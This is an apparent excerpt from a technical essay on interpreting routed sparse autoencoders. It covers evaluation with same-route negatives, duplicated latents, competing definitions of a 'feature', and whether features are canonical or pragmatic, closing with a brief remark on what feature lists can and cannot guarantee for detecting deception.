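Xu and colleagues report that descriptions of Scale SAE latents scored higher than those of Switch, TopK and Gated latents at every level of activation. As in their reconstruction tests, the TopK and Gated SAEs had only 768 latents. A latent in such a small dictionary may cover several subjects and so be harder to describe, which makes the comparison weak evidence about routing.

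The comparison with the Switch SAE is fairer because it is as wide as the Scale SAE, and the average latent in each is a candidate for one token in 32. Routing therefore excludes latents equally often in both, but the Scale SAE has fewer duplicates, which should reduce the number of negatives that contain the described concept. Its higher scores could reflect less duplication, clearer latents or both. They could also reflect a poorly trained Switch SAE, given how badly it reconstructed activations in the same experiments.

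### Negatives from the same route

Random negatives can also give the wrong description a higher score. Suppose a router sends 100 of 1,600 short passages to an expert that handles cooking, and 40% of the passages on each subject contain past-tense verbs. One of the expert's latents detects past-tense verbs, so it fires on 40 cooking passages. It is silent on the other 1,560, but 600 of those contain past-tense verbs, and it is silent on them only because the router sent them to other experts.

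The table shows a perfect scorer's accuracy with each of three possible descriptions, using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. In the last column, the non-activating passages come only from the 60 cooking passages on which the latent did not activate.

| Description | Random negatives | Same-expert negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooking" | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| "Past-tense verbs" | 0.81 | 1.00 |
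| "Past-tense verbs in cooking texts" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, "cooking" scores higher than "past-tense verbs", although it describes only the expert. It wrongly matches only 60 of the 1,560 silent passages, while "past-tense verbs" matches all 600 past-tense passages routed to other experts. With negatives from the same expert, "cooking" does no better than guessing. An explainer could easily produce that label, because every activating text it is given is about cooking. Also giving it some same-expert negatives would help it identify what the latent detects.

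Researchers need random negatives to test whether a description predicts when the latent fires across all text, which includes the effect of the route. They also need same-expert negatives to test what the latent adds once the route is fixed.

The matching has to be done for individual tokens. If 16 experts were used equally and tokens were routed independently, a 32-token passage would have an 87% chance of sending at least one token to any given expert, so choosing passages that reach the expert somewhere would barely change the test. The researcher should instead mark one token in each passage and ask whether the latent fires there. In negative passages, the latent should have been a candidate at the marked token. For a Scale SAE, that means the latent's expert was among those selected, and for a hierarchical SAE, that its parent was active.

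This control doesn't explain every remaining zero, because the TopK step can set a candidate to zero even when it matches the token well, if other latents score higher. Recording the candidate's score before the TopK step would identify those cases.

Mudide and colleagues did not use same-route negatives, and Xu and colleagues followed their method, so the published scores for both routed SAEs probably lack this control. Herbst and colleagues used a related restriction, testing neurons in an expert in the language model only on tokens that the router sent to that expert. RouterInterp's scores instead measure how well descriptions predict which tokens reach an expert.

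### Sensitivity and effects when the route varies

A sensitivity test on a routed latent mixes two causes of failure. Suppose a language model writes ten texts that should activate a latent, each with one relevant token. The router sends six of those tokens to the latent's expert, and the latent fires on five of the six. Its sensitivity is 0.5, the product of the routing rate (0.6) and the firing rate on routed tokens (about 0.83). A low routing rate suggests that other experts handle part of the concept, while a low firing rate means that the latent misses cases even when its expert receives the token.

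Routing could make a latent's effect seem more consistent than it is. If an expert receives only recipes, a latent inside it may seem to have a consistent effect because all its contexts are similar. Adding the latent's decoder direction to activations from other routes would show whether the effect depends on those contexts.

Duplicates also complicate interventions. Removing a coffee latent from one expert leaves any copies in other experts active, so coffee could still influence the output on tokens the router sends there. Mudide and colleagues mention that duplication might make steering harder, but did not test this. To measure the effect of removing a concept from a routed dictionary, a researcher would have to find all its copies and remove them together.

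## Which definition of a feature survives routing

A researcher who wants to remove every copy of a coffee latent from a routed dictionary first has to decide that the copies are one feature. That decision depends on the definition of a feature. Researchers hold or use at least six, and routing creates cases in which these definitions conflict.

### Six definitions

Leask and colleagues define features as interpretable properties of the input that the model computes, so a person could recognise them.

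A feature may instead be a global direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis. The activation then contains the same vector, scaled by the feature's strength, whatever else is present. Elhage and colleagues think of features this way and also want representations to be decomposable, which means one feature's meaning doesn't depend on the values of the others.

In work on SAEs, a feature is usually one latent of one dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) defines a feature as an encoder direction paired with a decoder direction.

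A feature could also be a latent together with its route. The Gemma dictionary of Bistras and Johnson identifies each latent by its model expert and its position in that expert's bank, for example entry 40 in the bank for expert 76. They don't propose this as a definition of "feature". Under this scheme, a latent can be active, inactive or unscored on each token, instead of just active or inactive.

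A fifth candidate defines a feature as a region or subspace. Black and colleagues propose groups of polytopes as units and expect that one direction may need different interpretations in different polytopes. Shafran and colleagues use a region's centre and the subspace around it.

The last candidate defines a feature by its role in the model's computation. *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere. Smith's example is a program's loop counter, which has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Barez and colleagues list three tests for a feature's causal role. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour (sufficiency), and it should not affect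 other concepts (specificity).

These definitions concern different kinds of things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the content of a representation, such as coffee, from its vehicle, the part of the model that carries it. A property of the input is content, and a direction in the model's activations may be a vehicle. A latent is neither because it belongs to the SAE, not the model, but its decoder direction may match a vehicle.

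*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* combines definitions. Its working hypothesis is that an interpretable feature must respond reliably to a human concept, and that changing the feature must change the same concept in the output. A latent in a Switch SAE could fail this standard solely because of how the input is routed.

### Four cases

The table applies the six definitions to four cases from earlier sections. The sources do not discuss these cases together, so the entries are inferences from the definitions.

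| Definition | One coffee direction in two dictionary experts | "Corgi" child latent when its "dog" parent is off | Axes that can rotate within a region | Java latent fed by two model experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | One feature | Present if the text is about a corgi | Independent of the axes | One feature |
| Global direction | One feature | Present if the activation contains it | Axes not determined | One feature |
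| Latent | Two features | Absent | New axes, new features | One feature |
| Latent plus route | Two features | Unscored | New axes, new features | One for each expert or set of experts |
| Region or subspace | Two regions, but one shared line | Present if the activation lies in the corgi region | One subspace | One if the sums lie in one region |
| Role | One if the copies are interchangeable | Present if the model uses it | Later weights may favour certain axes | One if later layers respond alike |

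In the first case, "two features" is a poor answer if the claim is about the language model, because a researcher could retrain the SAE with eight dictionary experts and get eight coffee latents without changing the model. The answer is still useful as a description of the dictionary.

The property definition gives stable answers in all four cases, but only because a property of a text doesn't depend on any model. Having an even number of letters is a recognisable property, for example, but a language model might never compute it. Leask and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the model compute the property, but then the researcher needs evidence about the model's computation. Elhage and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that a model might use a property nobody yet understands. They suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, could discover an important chemical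 structure before people understand it.

### When the parent is off

A child latent seems to need its parent, and an invented example shows how much. Let "dog" be (2, 0, 0) and "car" be (0, 0, 2), and let adding (0, 1, 0) turn a dog into a corgi or a car into a convertible. A corgi is (2, 1, 0), a convertible is (0, 1, 2), and a poodle is (2, −1, 0).

The direction (0, 1, 0) has two meanings, so it isn't decomposable in the sense of Elhage and colleagues. But a later neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) outputs 1 for the corgi and 0 for the poodle and the convertible. This neuron needs no parent latent, so if the SAE's "dog" latent fails to fire, the SAE misses the corgi but the language model can still detect it.

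The example also shows why a model might avoid reusing a direction in this way. A corgi in an ordinary car and an ordinary dog in a convertible would both be (2, 1, 2), so the two scenes would be indistinguishable if one token's activation had to represent the whole scene. To distinguish them, a model would have to use at least slightly different vectors for "corgi given dog" and "convertible given car", and each vector could then have a single meaning. So a child's dependence on its parent may be a real property of the model's geometry or a result of how the SAE divides its latents. Comparing the child directions under different parents would help to determine which.

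### Choosing axes with later weights

Rotating the axes of a factor analyzer doesn't change how well it fits the activations, so if activations are the only evidence, only the subspace counts as a feature. The language model's later weights provide further evidence, because the rotation doesn't change them.

Suppose a region has the axes (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a later neuron has input weights (1, 0, 0). One unit along the first axis changes the neuron's input by 2, and one unit along the second doesn't change it. After a 45-degree rotation, the axes are (1.41, 0.71, 0) and (−1.41, 0.71, 0), and one unit along each changes the input by 1.41 and −1.41 respectively. The rotated axes no longer separate the direction that affects this neuron's input from the one that doesn't.

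Elhage and colleagues discuss a different change of axes, which transforms all of a model's word embeddings and applies the inverse transformation to the weights that read them. The resulting model is identical except for its coordinates, so individual coordinates of an embedding have no special status. Because this change alters the weights along with the activations, it preserves the relation between them, and the role definition depends on that relation.

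Later weights may not determine whether individual lines or the whole subspace should count as features, though. If many neurons read along the same few lines, those lines are good candidates, but if every neuron reads a different mixture, no pair of axes is special and the subspace remains the better unit.

### The difficulty with roles

The role definition gives the most sensible answers in the four cases, but it requires a rule for when two roles are the same. Smith describes looking for the circuit that handles relative clauses in small language models. Several SAE latents seemed to have the same role in that circuit, tracking whether a noun was singular or plural. Over the whole dataset, however, many of them had different, more specific roles on the examples that activated them most.

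Counting two roles as the same only when they have identical effects on the output would produce far too many features. Hoang and colleagues found very few latents with one consistent effect, so nearly every context would create a new role. A looser rule requires deciding which differences matter, and that depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

Roles also take more work to establish than descriptions. Liu and Deng predict a latent's role from weights by calculating which tokens its decoder direction makes more likely and how that direction would affect the next attention layer. They then remove the latent to check the prediction. On average across layers, 24% of latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 26% for Gemma 2 9B promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". These percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection.

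In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing a token-promoting latent had a larger effect on the score of its main token than removing another latent that wrote equally strongly at the same position. This held in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test. Latents that don't promote a coherent group of tokens may still matter. For example, a latent could change which earlier words the next layer attends to without promoting any particular word. The role definition can count such a latent as a feature even if it matches no recognisable property of the text.

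### Does it matter whose router it is?

In the first case, the extra coffee latent seems to be an artefact because the language model never runs the SAE's router, whereas a mixture-of-experts model does run its native router. This suggests a general argument:

1. A feature is something that the language model uses.
2. The language model does not use a learned route, which belongs to the analyst's tool.
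3. A difference between latents that comes from a learned route is therefore an artefact.
4. The language model does use its native route, which determines the weights that process each token.
5. A difference that comes from a native route may therefore be a difference between features.

This argument is an inference from how the two kinds of dictionary work, and no source appears to state all of it. But many researchers accept something like its first premise. For example, Zhuo and colleagues write that SAE latents approximate "the features the model itself uses".

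That premise doesn't fit every use of an SAE. Peng and colleagues describe studies that use SAEs to find which concepts predict engagement with news headlines. A latent that predicts engagement on new headlines is useful for this purpose even if the language model doesn't use the corresponding direction. The argument therefore applies only to claims about the model.

### A learned route can follow real structure

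The second premise isn't enough to establish the third. The SAE's encoder isn't part of the language model either, so if everything that came from the analyst's tool were an artefact, every latent would be one. Whether a route is an artefact depends on whether it follows a difference that exists in the model without the SAE.

A learned router could follow divisions in the model's own representations, because it takes the model's activations as input and is trained to reduce reconstruction error. If the model represents computer code and recipes in different subspaces, the router may learn to separate them. Load balancing can work against this by splitting a common concept arbitrarily between experts.

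A researcher could test a boundary by adding the same amount of the coffee direction to both activations in many pairs. The router would send half of the pairs to a single dictionary expert and split the other half between two experts, with the distance between activations matched across the two groups. The researcher would then measure how much the resulting change in the model's output differs between the two activations in each pair. If the difference is larger for the split pairs, the boundary probably follows a change in how the model uses the direction. If not, the two coffee latents are better regarded as one feature.

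The polytope lens suggests a second test, counting how many later neurons switch on or off between the two activations in each pair. A router boundary that coincides with many such switches is more likely to be relevant to the model's computation. Neither test requires the language model to run the SAE's router.

### What a native route changes

The final step of the argument is sound for the input to a mixture-of-experts layer. Suppose the input contains the coffee direction (1, 0) at strength 2. Expert A has a neuron with weights (1, 0), which receives 2 from this direction. Expert B has a neuron with weights (0, 1), which receives nothing from it. The direction is the same in both cases, but whether the layer uses it can depend on which expert the router picks.

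The layer's output is different, because later layers receive only the sum of the experts' outputs. A Java vector affects those layers the same way whichever expert produced it.

Later layers could still detect which expert had run if the rest of the output differed between experts. Suppose expert A writes (3, 1, 0) and expert B writes (3, 0, 1), where the first coordinate represents Java. A neuron that reads only the first coordinate receives 3 in both cases, but another neuron could identify the expert by comparing the second and third coordinates. The model would then have one Java direction and a separate signal for which expert ran.

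Such signals are plausible in the Gemma layer that Bistras and Johnson studied, where each expert can write in at most 704 of 2,816 dimensions. But eight experts run for each token, and together they have 5,632 hidden values. Even with a list of the eight that ran, a reader would have only 2,816 numbers, which in general aren't enough to recover each expert's contribution without a further assumption, such as that most of the hidden values are zero.

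Later layers might also be able to reconstruct the router's choice, because the residual stream still contains the activation on which that choice was based. Whether trained models do this is an open question. Bistras and Johnson conclude that the model has "already carved its computation at useful joints", but they did not test what later layers read.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tested how single experts contribute to recalling facts. The contribution of expert 69 in layer 44 of Qwen3 had a specific effect on held-out examples, but the contribution of the expert selected in Mixtral did not. Even in Qwen3, much of the layer's effect remained after accounting for that expert. The results may differ because Qwen3's 128 experts can have narrower roles than Mixtral's eight, but the two models differ in many other ways.

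The Qwen3 result supports using experts to explain where a model produces information. It is weaker evidence that a feature belongs to one expert, because the same vector from another expert would have the same effect on later layers.

The Java case can therefore reasonably be counted as one feature for the later layers that read it, or as two sources for anyone studying how the layer produced it. Results from Zhuo and colleagues suggest that such shared features are not coincidences. For each pair of experts, they measured the overlap between the sets of latents that each expert dominated. GPT-5.5 had placed both experts in the same subject group in 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap at layer 30, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. One of those 19 pairs consisted of two experts that both handled JavaScript. The shared latents contributed to the labels on which the groups were based,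 but they made up a median of only 12% of the experts' sets.

### Is there a correct list to find?

All of this assumes that "how many features are there?" has a correct answer, as realists about features believe. Williams and colleagues quote a review by Bereska and Gavves that describes the goal as finding "the true, disentangled features", and Sharkey and colleagues on "carving neural networks at their joints".

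Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

Researchers have good reasons to hope for such units. Elhage and colleagues note that similar features form reliably in different models, and that "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Independent units would also let researchers understand a large model one part at a time. Paulo and Belrose connect the search with the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and then check safety claims, such as that the model will never lie.

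Because separate training runs find different latents, Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Leask and colleagues reached a similar position from their stitching and meta-SAE results. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation rather than the true features.

A realist can reply that these results show only that SAEs fail to find the correct units. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to a training loss with many local optima, and correct units could exist even if runs reach different optima. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist and suggest looking for them with other methods.

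Smith questions whether there is a correct set of features to find. It isn't clear whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the simpler concept, or whether a model should represent them with separate features. Some of a model's knowledge may also not be represented as a feature anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a deep search through possible continuations, and the reason need not be stored in any internal variable.

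Even a complete list of concepts could leave out what the model does with them. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

Williams and colleagues make a more general case for pluralism. Biologists can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger mechanism or explain it through the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the only correct one. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for someone who assumes a single right level of detail. Researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

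The Java latent fits this view well. Predicting how later layers will respond takes only one feature for the whole layer, while someone who wants to remove an expert needs to know which latents it feeds. Both descriptions can be accurate without either being the only true one. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that removing an expert would mainly affect the latents it dominates, which researchers could test.

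Song and colleagues object that pragmatism can make it too easy to accept unstable features. Explanations built from features that change with every training run are hard to check. They agree that a single run can be useful for early exploration, but they want researchers to measure and improve consistency. A pragmatist can accept this, because a decomposition that another researcher can't reproduce is less useful for most purposes. But consistency alone wouldn't show that the features were canonical.

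On the pragmatic view, a dictionary can also fail. Peng and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which, across 113 tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did not outperform classifiers trained on raw activations. They conclude that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. A routed dictionary needs the same kind of test for each use.

The disagreement matters for safety. Smith distinguishes between finding an example of worrying behaviour and guaranteeing that none exists. Finding an example doesn't require a canonical list of features, since a single latent that reliably reveals deception would be valuable even if another dictionary divided the concept differently. A guarantee based on listing features requires a complete list and, if the routing is learned, knowing which latents the router excluded on each text.
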